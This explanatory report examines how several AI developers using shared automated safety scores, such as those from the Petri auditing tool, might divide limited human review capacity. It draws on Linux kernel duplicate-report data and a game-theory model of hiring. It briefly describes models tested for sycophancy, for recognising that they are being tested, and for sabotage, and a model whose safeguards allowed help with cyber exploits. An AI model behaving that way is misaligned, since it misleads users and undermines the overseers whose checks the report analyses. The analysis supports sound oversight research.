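# Shared safety scores and limited review capacity: how several AI developers would divide their reviews of the same models

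## The situation: one score, many models, few reviewers

AI developers test their models for behavior that could cause serious harm, such as deceiving users or helping with a cyberattack. Software now does much of the first round of testing. One AI system can put another through more than a hundred simulated conversations in a few hours and rate how it behaved. In-depth review by people is slower and needs specialists, so reviewers can also use the ratings to decide which models to look at first.

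Several developers using the same ratings can each review only a few models in depth. If they all start with the worst-rated models, they review the same few and nobody reviews the rest. They might find more unsafe models by reviewing different ones, although a second or third review of a suspicious model can catch a problem that the first reviewer missed. No published study appears to examine AI developers in this position. The closest formal work is about hiring, where several firms rank the same applicants with one algorithm.

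### A small example

Suppose there are six models, A to F, and three developers. An automated test gives each model a *shared score*, *s*, which all three developers can see. In the calculations, *s* is the probability that the model has a serious safety problem, so a higher score is worse. Each developer has two *review slots*, and each slot allows one in-depth review of one model. The six slots would be enough to review every model once.

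Suppose the developers choose without consulting each other. The first picks A and B, the second A and C, and the third A and D. Suppose also that a review of an unsafe model has a 0.5 chance of finding its problem, called the *detection probability*, *q*. All these numbers are invented.

| Model | Score (*s*) | Overlap | Chance that the model is unsafe and a reviewer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
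| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

*Overlap* is the number of developers reviewing the same model. *Coverage* is the number of different models that receive at least one review, which is four here. The last column gives the chance that a model is unsafe and at least one reviewer notices. If *m* developers review a model and their misses are independent, the chance that they all miss a real problem is (1 − *q*)^*m*, so the value in the last column is *s* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*). For model A, three reviewers all miss a real problem with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so at least one notices it with probability 0.875, and the value in the last column is 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525.

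The column adds up to 1.125, which is the *expected detections*, the expected number of unsafe models that at least one reviewer identifies. The scores add up to 2.1, the expected number of unsafe models in the pool, so this division of the work finds a little over half of them on average. The third review of A adds only 0.075 to the total, while a first review of E would have added 0.10, even though E's score is a third of A's.

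The total counts every unsafe model equally, however much damage each could do. Treating the misses as independent is another simplification, and probably a generous one, since reviewers at different companies may well use similar methods and overlook similar things.

### Where a score comes from

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is an example of software that can produce ratings of this kind. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it as open source in October 2025. Each run uses three models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge.

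The run starts from a seed, a paragraph in ordinary language that describes a situation. One built-in seed tests whether the target flatters a user who is having a manic episode. The auditor uses the seed to invent the user and draft the target's standing instructions, then converses with the target, simulating any tools the scenario calls for. A conversation can run to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind to an earlier point and try another approach. Afterwards the judge reads the transcript and rates it on dimensions such as sycophancy or signs that the target identified the conversation as a test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation currently lists more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, each rated from 1 to 10 with a written justification that cites particular messages.

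That yields thousands of ratings per model, which have to be summarized. Anthropic averaged them in a pilot with 111 seeds and 14 models. On an overall measure of misaligned behavior, scored from 0 to 1, the published averages ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.44 for the worst of four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Claude Opus 3 was not among those four, but it was at the top of the sycophancy chart with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Which models top a list therefore depends on the dimension chosen, or on the weights used to combine the dimensions.

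An average like 0.44 also differs from the score *s* in the example. The average describes how badly a model behaved across a set of deliberately difficult scenarios, so 0.44 does not mean a 44% chance that the model has a serious safety problem. To convert an average into *s*, somebody would have to compare past averages with what in-depth reviews later found. Anyone who wants to calculate expected detections needs this comparison, but developers who only want to know which model to review first can skip it because they need only the order.

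Anthropic called the pilot "very provisional" but argued that even coarse measurements help people triage their work. Petri already supports triage on a small scale by putting the most worrying transcripts at the top for people to read first. The judge can be wrong about a transcript, and then people read the wrong ones.

Petri is now used outside Anthropic, the company that made it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a pre-release version to build evaluations for its testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, AISI later made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Anthropic itself has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, it handed development over to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that the industry would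 regard the results as neutral. The new version separates the auditor from the target so that users can adjust each independently. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* documents an add-on that tests coding agents inside the software they run in during real use, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A neutral host removes one obstacle to a shared score, since few companies would want a competitor to grade their models. But whoever runs Petri still picks the auditor, judge, seeds and dimensions, so two developers who choose differently can get different rankings of the same models. The situation in the example would arise only if the developers agreed on the settings or all relied on one published set of results.

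### How scarce review is

Reconstructing what an AI agent did from a long transcript is harder than running the software. It can take significant time and subject-matter expertise, according to AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces a tool meant to help.

Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week from the company's own AI agents as potentially harmful, according to company disclosures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). People review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, after automated filtering and AI-written summaries have narrowed them down. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people review about 0.0001% of the agents' activity, or less. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the transcripts from internal coding agents went on to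 further review.

These figures count transcripts and can't be converted into review slots, because an in-depth review of one model could require reading a great many transcripts and designing new tests. People may also have been able to do more than the 50 reviews they did, since the filters may have been right to discard most of the other flags. The figures do show that a large AI developer uses automated ratings to decide what its staff will look at, and that the staff then look at very little. No developer appears to publish how many outside models it could review in depth in a year, which is the number needed to settle the matter here.

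Anthropic uses a score in a similar way for conversations with the public. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful and what kind of harm was involved, and it includes a priority score for human review. That score sets the order in which people review conversations, but it is used inside a single company, so nobody outside that company works from the same list.

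Waiting for reviewers can also delay training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, then restarted most of them but kept some paused until people could check them by hand.

The closest thing to a count for whole models is a review of published safety test results by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

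The companies may have kept some tests private, and some published results can't be traced to a particular model. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, but most of the results it has reported are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. So the true share of tested models is probably higher than 3.6%, perhaps much higher. An outside developer deciding how to use a review slot still has little information about most of these releases, so a shared automated score would be tempting.

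### When several developers would review the same model

Developers mostly test their own models before release, so their reviews rarely overlap. Reviews can overlap when several developers have a reason to examine the same model from someone else.

Open-weight models are the clearest case. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes growing adoption of Chinese models in the United States. A company that runs a model takes on its faults. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, it found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. It also noted that people who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. Ten companies considering running GLM-5.2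 would have much the same reason to check it, and nothing in the arrangement would stop all ten from doing the same work.

Something similar happens when one company builds its model on another's. Stanford HAI recounts that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A flaw in the base model can carry over into the models built on it, so one developer's review could help the others if that developer shares the result.

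Developers can also agree to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the early summer of 2025 and published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, as eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported. Each company used its own internal tests, and both relaxed some of their models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the testing. OpenAI (2025) warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because each company knew its own models far better than the other's.

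The exercise is the best-documented case of developers reviewing each other's models, but it differs from the example in most of the ways that matter. There was no shared score and no pool to choose from. Each of the two companies had agreed to test the other's models, so they did not have to decide who would review what. OpenAI also ran its tests on its own four models for comparison, so those models went through both companies' tests. OpenAI found the other company's tests useful because they covered areas that its own tests had not emphasized, such as whistleblowing. This is some evidence that a repeated review by a different team can add something, though it comes from a participant's own account, which does not count the problems that only one of the two teams found.

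Looser forms of cross-testing also exist. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship program worked with researchers at another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, to generate more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing principles. Anthropic reported that models from four companies responded very differently to many of them. METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from multiple organizations on its premises, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Several reviewers would then deliberately examine the same developer's systems.

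No public document appears to describe several developers using one shared score to choose which models to review from the same pool, though the standards body the industry is planning could change that. So there is no record of how much their choices would overlap or how many unsafe models they would miss. Answers have to come from calculation and from other fields where competitors share a rating. AI developers' experience can supply some of the inputs, such as how scarce review is and how a score is produced.

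## What happens when every developer reviews from the top of the list

Anyone who has the scores and knows how each developer chooses can work out the overlap before any reviews start. For example, four developers might each have ten review slots for a pool of 200 models. Under *top-down selection*, each developer reviews the highest-scored models. Because they all use the same scores, they all pick the same ten, so those models get four reviews each and the other 190 get none. If the developers agreed to split the top 40 between them, their 40 slots would be enough to review each of those models once.

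Under top-down selection, extra developers don't add coverage. Ten developers with ten slots each would have 100 slots in total but would still review only ten models. Reviews would reach further down the list only if at least one developer had more than ten slots.

### If each developer picks at random

Suppose the developers can't agree on a split, perhaps because they don't want to tell each other what they are testing, so each one picks ten models at random from the top 40.

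Consider any one of those 40 models. A given developer picks it with probability 10/40, or 0.25, and passes over it with probability 0.75. The developers choose independently, so the chance that all four pass over it is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, about 0.316. The chance that at least one picks it is therefore about 0.684. That holds for each of the 40 models, and averages can simply be added up, so the expected coverage is 40 × 0.684, or about 27 models. With *m* for the number of models on the shortlist (and no longer for the number of reviewers), *k* for the slots per developer and *N* for the number of developers, the formula is

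*m*(1 − (1 − *k*/*m*)^*N*).

On average, about 17 of the 40 models would get one review, eight would get two, two would get three or four, and nearly 13 would get none. The number of models reviewed at least once would usually fall between 25 and 29, depending on the draw.

| How the four developers choose | Different models reviewed | Average reviews per reviewed model |
|---|---|---|
| All take the ten highest scores | 10 | 4 |
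| At random from the top 20 | 19 | 2.1 |
| At random from the top 40 | 27 | 1.5 |
| At random from the top 100 | 34 | 1.2 |
| At random from all 200 | 37 | 1.1 |
| Agreed split of the top 40 | 40 | 1 |

Most of the gain in coverage comes from widening the shortlist from the top ten models to the top 40, which adds 17 reviewed models. Widening it to the whole pool adds only ten more, and by then the developers are ignoring the score altogether. The coverage figure also doesn't show which models are missed. When developers pick at random from a shortlist of 40, the highest-scored model in the pool has a 32% chance of getting no review, which a safety team would find hard to defend if that model later caused harm.

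The developers needn't all follow the same rule. A model's chance of being reviewed is one minus the product of every developer's chance of passing over it, and expected coverage is the sum of these chances across all the models. If two of the four developers work top-down and the other two pick at random from the top 40, the top ten are certain to get a review. Each of the next 30 has a chance of 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.44, so expected coverage is about 23 models.

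This analysis assumes the developers' rules stay fixed, but competitors who notice the crowding might change theirs. Coverage also isn't the same as expected detections.

### What breaks up the concentration

Four real developers would probably not pick exactly the same ten models. They might differ for several reasons, although nobody appears to have measured any of these reasons among AI developers. The numbers here are again invented.

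Ties are one reason developers might review different models. Averages over thousands of ratings rarely tie, but published scores might be rounded or grouped into bands such as "high risk". Suppose 30 models share the top band. If each developer picks ten of them at random, the formula gives a coverage of 24. But developers may well break ties in the same way, for example by starting with the most widely used models, and then they would all review the same ten.

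Developers might also skip their own models, since they have already tested those before release, but this adds little coverage. Suppose each of the four developers built two of the top ten models, and none of them built the 11th or 12th. Each developer skips its own two and reviews the 11th and 12th instead, as do the other three. Together they cover 12 models rather than 10. If the pool contains only other companies' open-weight models, the developers have none of their own to skip, so coverage doesn't change.

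Private information can raise coverage further. A developer that already runs a model may have seen it do something odd that the automated test missed. If each developer spends six slots at the top of the shared list and four on models it has its own reasons to suspect, coverage could reach 22 models, provided that no two developers suspect the same one. Software security offers some evidence that different people find different things. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied security flaws reported in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Outside "bug hunters", whom the browser makers pay for valid reports, found significantly different types of flaws from the companies' own security teams. But those people were searching without a shared list to guide them.

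Finally, developers may care about different dangers. If two developers each review the top ten models ranked by help with cyberattacks, and two others each review the top ten ranked by sycophancy, together they cover 20 models with two reviews each when the lists don't overlap, and 15 models when the lists share five. Results from Anthropic's Petri pilot suggest that such lists do differ. A single overall score would hide this difference, so publishing the separate ratings might spread the reviews across more models without extra work.

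### Duplicate reports on the Linux kernel's security list

The closest observed case of people ending up with the same targets because they use the same tool comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People who find a security flaw in the kernel can report it to a private mailing list, where a small team checks the report and helps the *maintainers*, the developers responsible for each part of the code, fix the flaw.

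In 2026 AI tools sharply increased the number of reports sent to that list. Willison (2026) reproduced a comment by Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, who said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That grew to perhaps ten a week over the following year, an increase he attributed to AI slop. From the start of 2026 it was five to ten a day, roughly 12 to 35 times the original rate. By then most of the reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them. Every day the team also saw two people report the same bug after using the same tool or slightly different ones, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

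Greg KH (Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on a public security mailing list, that different groups were reporting the same kernel issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In *Documentation*, an early May discussion of the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) mentioned up to three reports of one issue within two days. Two days later, Tarreau estimated that there had been about one duplicate a day over the previous week. Tarreau had also asked a model on a local machine to look for one class of bug across the kernel's networking code. Without being given any hint, the model found a bug that somebody else had recently published.

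Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on May 17 that the project's private list for bug reports had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the post, which announced a test version of Linux 7.1. Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports to the right people or explaining that they had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier. Torvalds also blamed the list's privacy, since people who can't see each other's reports can't tell that they are repeating them. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* similarly attributes the duplicates to researchers running the same AI tools on the same code and filing separately.

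### How the kernel developers responded

An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page told people to copy the security team on every report, except for flaws that anyone could find with a widely available scanner, which they could take straight to a public list. In May the developers extended that reasoning to bugs found with AI. The revised page tells people to treat these bugs as public because several researchers find them at once, "often on the same day", but to keep the *reproducer*, the code that triggers the bug, private. People writing to large groups of maintainers now need to copy the security team only on their first few reports.

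A further rewrite followed in November, and Torvalds merged it for Linux 7.4-rc5. Under the new procedure, the finder posts a fix and a description of the bug in public, then sends the report and reproducer privately to the maintainers with a reference to the public fix (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Security teams normally hold back news of a flaw until a fix is ready, but according to the guide, secrecy here "would protect nobody". Other changes limit the demands on the maintainers' attention. Newcomers must send one report and wait until somebody confirms that it is in good shape before sending another (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). If a finder leaves questions unanswered for more than seven days, the team will most likely drop the report.

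These rules make earlier finds visible, which helps only if the next person looks before writing, but they don't divide the code among the people searching it. Kernel developers don't appear to have published a count of duplicates since May, so it's hard to tell how well the rules have worked. The workload was still heavy in November. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds thought it might be starting to ease, because the lead developer of one part of the kernel had said fixes were arriving faster than new bugs. Torvalds thought most other parts hadn't reached that point. The article also reports that Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at Arm, was giving up most reviewing outside the areas that Stoakes maintains.

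One developer objected that publicly announcing a bug alerts many more people to it, when perhaps only a few knew of it. Tarreau replied that criminals had probably been using such bugs for weeks or months, and that withholding the reproducers would at least slow down unskilled attackers.

### How unusual the duplicates are

If one of the five to ten reports each day was a duplicate, 10–20% were duplicates. This estimate is rough because Tarreau gave the two numbers at different times, and the daily volume may have changed in between.

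Duplicate reports are also common in software security. Of the 25,358 valid security reports that Atefi and colleagues collected for Chromium from 2008 to 2022, 3,905 were duplicates, or about 15%. For Firefox, 1,262 of 6,066 reports from 2012 to 2022 were duplicates, or about 21%. Both counts include reports from the companies' own staff and from outsiders, but exclude repeated reports by the same person. Bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find, may see more duplicates. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts them at 30–40% of submissions, but it gives this figure as background and did not measure it.

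Duplicate reports were common in browser security long before the current AI tools, but the speed at which they reached kernel developers looks new. In Chromium's stable releases, about 81 days passed on average between the first report of a flaw and the fix, which left plenty of time for someone else to find it. Kernel developers were getting a similar share of duplicates within days.

The AI vendor ROI AI (2026), writing in the same thread as Kroah-Hartman, had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence against the maintainers' account, because if 15% of reports are duplicates and each report is an independent draw, a batch of 12 will contain none about one time in seven. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer in that thread, listed the maintainers of three DNS servers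 (BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS) as facing floods similar to the kernel's.

### What carries over to reviews of AI models

The developers in the example share a published ranking, which is the same for everyone who reads it. Bug hunters share a search tool, and what it finds depends on who is using it. Tarreau, who had found bugs with such tools, thought that the results depend a lot on how a person works with the tool and even more on luck. With the same number of people, a shared ranking should therefore produce more overlap than a shared search tool. But larger groups produce more duplicates, and four developers are far fewer than the unknown number of people who have used AI to look for bugs in the kernel.

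Nobody assigns bug hunters slots. They can search as much code as they have resources for and submit whatever they find. The formula's *N* and *k* therefore have no equivalent here, so the kernel's duplicate rate can't be used to check the 27 models in the example or to predict what four developers would do. The case does show that people can converge on the same targets without coordinating, even when their tools differ slightly. Developers who each ran their own version of an automated test might therefore still review many of the same models.

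ROI AI also argued that duplicates are useful because they show which bugs to fix first. That seems right for software, because if two strangers have found a flaw independently, an attacker may well find it too. When two developers choose the same model from a shared list, their agreement is not extra evidence that the model should come first, because both choices come from the same score. They learn something extra only when they compare the results of their reviews.

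The wasted effort also falls on different people. Someone who has an AI tool write a kernel report may put very little work into it, but a maintainer has to read it, recognize it as a duplicate and reply, so most of the waste falls on maintainers. Bug bounties are harsher on the finder, who can spend weeks on a flaw and earn nothing because only the first report gets paid. A developer that reviews the same model as three others loses one of its own ten review slots to the duplication.

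## When competitors spread out by themselves: the hiring analysis

In the calculations so far, each developer followed a fixed rule. *Hiring under Congestion and Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) instead models firms that choose for themselves whom to interview. The firms hire from one pool of applicants and see the same algorithm's scores. If each firm tries to hire as many people as it can, the firms spread out and together hire more people than if they had all interviewed from the top of the list. The paper appeared in February 2025 and was revised in February 2026.

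Many employers use the same hiring software. As of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026). Two customers of one vendor may see different scores for the same applicant, so assuming that all employers see the same score is a simplification.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had earlier studied whether firms should share an algorithm at all, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, each firm chooses between a common ranking and a less accurate private one. They found that every firm may prefer the common ranking even though the firms would make better hires overall if they all used their private ones. In Baek and colleagues' model, every firm already has the shared score and only decides whom to interview.

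### The rules of the game

There are *N* firms. Every firm can see each applicant's score *s*, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the applicant passes an interview. Each firm can interview a share *c* of the pool, and all firms choose at the same time. A firm makes an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers picks one at random.

A firm's payoff is the share of the applicant pool it hires, so 0.18 means 180 hires from 1,000 applicants. Every hire counts the same, so a firm prefers high-scoring applicants only because they are more likely to pass.

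Now suppose *n* firms interview the same applicant. If the outcomes are *perfectly correlated*, the applicant passes every interview or fails every one. With probability *s* all *n* firms make an offer, and each of them then has a 1/*n* chance of being chosen. Each firm's payoff from this applicant is therefore

*s*/*n*.

If the outcomes are *independent*, the applicant has a fresh chance *s* of passing each interview. As with reviewers whose misses are independent, the chance that at least one firm succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. The firms are interchangeable, so each has an equal share of that chance:

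(1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*)/*n*.

Baek and colleagues give a longer derivation of the same formula. A given firm makes an offer with probability *s*. If *i* of the other *n* − 1 firms also make one, the applicant accepts the given firm's offer with probability 1/(*i* + 1). Averaging over the possible values of *i* gives the expression above.

An applicant with a score of 0.5 is worth 0.5 to a firm with no competition. If a second firm interviews the same person, each firm's payoff falls to 0.25 with correlated outcomes and to 0.375 with independent ones. The two firms split the same 0.5 when outcomes are correlated, but when they are independent, the second interview also raises the chance that somebody hires the applicant from 0.5 to 0.75.

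In both cases a firm's payoff rises with the applicant's score and falls with each extra competitor. The firms spread out because competitors lower their payoffs, but a safety team's payoff may not fall when others review the same model.

### What an equilibrium looks like

A set of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if no firm can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Top-down selection isn't a Nash equilibrium because a firm could gain by replacing its lowest-scored interviewee, whom every other firm is also interviewing, with somebody just below the cutoff. The new applicant is almost as likely to pass, and no other firm is interviewing them.

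At an equilibrium, applicants with higher scores get at least as many interviews as those with lower scores. Otherwise, some firm would be interviewing a lower-scoring applicant who has more interviews while passing over a higher-scoring one who has fewer, and it would gain by swapping them. Any equilibrium can therefore be described by a series of score thresholds. Applicants below the first threshold, τ₁, get no interview, those between τ₁ and τ₂ get one, those between τ₂ and τ₃ get two, and so on.

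Baek and colleagues prove that a set of choices is an equilibrium exactly when it has such thresholds and meets three further conditions. First, each firm uses all its interviews. Second, the payoff from an applicant right at a threshold never falls from one threshold to the next. Third, if that payoff rises between two thresholds, any firm that interviews applicants just above the lower one must also interview those just below the higher one. Otherwise it would switch from the first group to the second.

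In an *equal-utility equilibrium* the payoff is the same at every threshold. One way to find it is to set a minimum payoff, say 0.2, and let firms add interviews with an applicant as long as each firm involved still gets at least 0.2. The minimum is then lowered if this uses fewer interviews than the firms have, or raised if it uses more. Some minimum always makes the number of interviews used equal the number available, so this kind of equilibrium always exists.

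With a minimum of 0.2 and at least four firms, applicants get the following numbers of interviews:

| Interviews | Scores, if outcomes are correlated | Scores, if outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.20–0.23 |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.23–0.26 |
| 3 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.26–0.33 |
| 4 | 0.8–1 | 0.33–1 |

With correlated outcomes, the number of interviews rises in even steps with an applicant's score, because an applicant needs twice the score to be worth sharing between two firms and three times the score to be worth sharing among three. With independent outcomes, nearly everyone who gets an interview gets four. An applicant with a score of 0.5 attracts as many firms as one with a score of 1 because a firm's payoff is almost the same, 0.234 from the first and 0.25 from the second. Four interviews of the first applicant produce two offers on average, while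 the second is certain to get four, so a firm that makes the first an offer has fewer rivals on average.

The two columns describe different firms. If scores are spread evenly, there are an average of two interviews per applicant in the pool in the correlated column and about three in the independent column.

### Two firms with few interviews

Suppose two firms, A and B, have correlated outcomes, and applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a tenth of applicants score above 0.9, another tenth between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. Each firm can interview 20% of the applicants (*c* = 0.2).

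With correlated outcomes, a second interview of the same applicant never produces an extra hire, so the total number of hires depends only on which applicants get at least one interview. If those are all the applicants above a cutoff *t*, the total is (1 − *t*²)/2.

Under top-down selection, both firms interview everyone above 0.8. Together they hire (1 − 0.64)/2 = 0.18, or 0.09 each. At equilibrium, everyone above 0.6 gets exactly one interview, and the firms together hire (1 − 0.36)/2 = 0.32. Neither firm would gain by changing whom it interviews, because each of its current applicants is worth at least 0.6 to it, and an applicant shared with the other firm would be worth at most 0.5.

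The total is the same however the firms divide these applicants. For example, A could take the top tenth and the third tenth, leaving the second and fourth to B. A would then skip applicants who score 0.85 and interview applicants who score 0.75. This makes sense because B is already interviewing the applicants at 0.85, though it looks like a mistake to anyone who can see only A's list. Each applicant at 0.85 would be worth 0.425 to A, while each applicant at 0.75 is worth the full 0.75.

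With this split, A hires 0.17 and B hires 0.15. If A takes the top two tenths instead, A hires 0.18 and B hires 0.14. B gets the worse half but still hires much more than the 0.09 it would hire if both firms worked top-down.

### Why some overlap survives

If each firm can interview 35% of the pool (*c* = 0.35), top-down selection covers everyone above 0.65 and produces (1 − 0.4225)/2, or about 0.289. A planner who controlled both firms would give everyone above 0.3 one interview, for a total of 0.455.

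The firms wouldn't follow that plan if they could choose. One of them would have to interview people scoring barely above 0.3. It would rather share anyone above 0.6, whose value is more than 0.3 even when split between two firms. It would accept the low scorers only if it already had everyone above 0.6 to itself, but those people make up 40% of the pool, more than it can interview.

To find the equal-utility equilibrium, note that the second threshold must be twice the first. The share of applicants above τ₁ plus the share above τ₂ must equal the 0.7 that the firms can interview between them:

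(1 − τ₁) + (1 − 2τ₁) = 0.7.

This gives τ₁ = 13/30, about 0.433, and τ₂ = 13/15, about 0.867. Applicants between the thresholds get one interview, and the top 13% get two. The total is about 0.406, well above the total under top-down selection but below the planner's 0.455.

The shortfall arises because a firm can gain by taking a hire from its competitor, which adds nothing to the total. When a firm joins its competitor in interviewing an applicant at 0.9, it gains 0.45 and its competitor loses 0.45. If it had instead interviewed an applicant at 0.4 whom nobody else wanted, the total would have risen by 0.4, but the firm would have gained 0.05 less.

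The same two firms can also settle on a *variable-utility equilibrium*, in which the payoffs at the thresholds differ. In an example from Baek and colleagues, A interviews everyone from 0.4 to 0.55 and from 0.8 to 1, and B interviews everyone from 0.55 to 0.8 and from 0.9 to 1. An applicant at 0.4 is worth 0.4 to A. A would gain more from sharing an applicant at 0.89, but it already interviews everyone in that range, so it has no better use for the slot. Only the top tenth get two interviews, and the total is 0.42.

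With correlated outcomes, variable-utility equilibria always produce more hires than the equal-utility one. Fewer candidates get several interviews, so the remaining interviews go to candidates further down the list. The 0.406 is therefore the lowest total the two firms could settle on.

Independent outcomes change the numbers in an unexpected direction. The last column below applies the independent payoff formula to the same two firms.

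| Arrangement | *c* = 0.2, correlated | *c* = 0.35, correlated | *c* = 0.35, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 0.18 | 0.289 | 0.336 |
| Equal-utility equilibrium | 0.32 | 0.406 | 0.398 |
| Central planner | 0.32 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Top-down selection does better with independent outcomes, because a second interview gives an applicant a second chance. The equilibrium does slightly worse, because a firm loses less by sharing an applicant, so the firms share more and 18% of applicants get two interviews instead of 13%. The planner still interviews everyone above 0.3 once, because a second interview adds *s*(1 − *s*) to the total, which is never more than 0.25, while a first interview of somebody at 0.3 adds 0.3.

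### How much the firms gain

Two ratios measure these differences. The *Price of Naive Selection* is the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the total under top-down selection. For two firms with correlated outcomes, it is 1.78 when *c* is 0.2 and 1.41 when *c* is 0.35. The *Price of Anarchy* is the planner's total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. For the same firms, it is 1 when *c* is 0.2 and 1.12 when *c* is 0.35.

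The Price of Naive Selection is always above 1, and the proof also shows that no firm does worse at equilibrium than it would if every firm interviewed from the top down. At equilibrium, any firm could switch to interviewing from the top, where it would face at most as many competitors as it does when every firm interviews that way. A firm that doesn't switch must already be doing at least as well as it would by switching.

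The ratio approaches *N* as capacity *c* shrinks toward zero. All the applicants any firm would interview then score close to 1, so *N* firms that avoid each other hire *N* times as many people as *N* firms that interview the same applicants. The ratio falls to 1 as *c* approaches 1, because every firm interviews nearly everybody whatever its strategy.

For evenly spread scores and correlated outcomes there is an exact formula between these extremes, as long as the firms can interview no more than half the pool between them:

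*N*(2 − *Nc*)/(2 − *c*).

Four firms that can each interview 5% of the pool correspond to four developers that can each review ten of 200 models. The formula gives a 3.7-fold gain, so they already get nearly all of the possible fourfold gain.

If capacity is fixed and the number of firms grows, the ratio levels off. For *c* = 0.2, it approaches 2.8 if outcomes are correlated and 5 if they are independent. The independent figure is higher because an applicant who keeps getting interviews eventually passes one, so with enough firms nearly the whole pool is hired. With correlated outcomes, an applicant who fails once fails everywhere, so the share of the pool hired can't exceed the average score, 0.5.

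The first version of the paper stated that the gain is larger with correlated outcomes for any capacity. The revised version states the opposite for very large numbers of firms. Which gain is larger depends on the number of firms. In the table above, two firms with *c* = 0.35 gain 41% with correlated outcomes and 19% with independent ones.

The Price of Anarchy approaches 1 when capacity is very small or there are very many firms. Baek and colleagues computed it for a range of capacities and numbers of firms between those extremes, and it stayed below 1.15. With correlated outcomes, it peaks at about 1.146, when the firms together can interview around 85% of the pool.

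The result depends heavily on the evenly spread scores used in all those computations. Suppose instead that four firms have ten interviews each, outcomes are correlated, and the pool of 200 has ten applicants who score 0.9 and 190 who score 0.2. If all four firms interview an applicant at 0.9, each gets 0.225 hires on average, which is more than the 0.2 it would get by interviewing one of the others alone. So all four interview the same ten people and together hire nine of them on average. A planner would also interview 30 of the others and hire 15 people in total on average, so the Price of Anarchy is 1.67. The Price of Naive Selection is 1, because top-down selection is now the equilibrium.

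The game technically requires a continuous range of scores, but scores bunched tightly around two values give nearly the same result. Safety scores would have this shape if a few models scored as alarming and the rest as fairly low risk, so competition alone might not spread the reviews across models at all.

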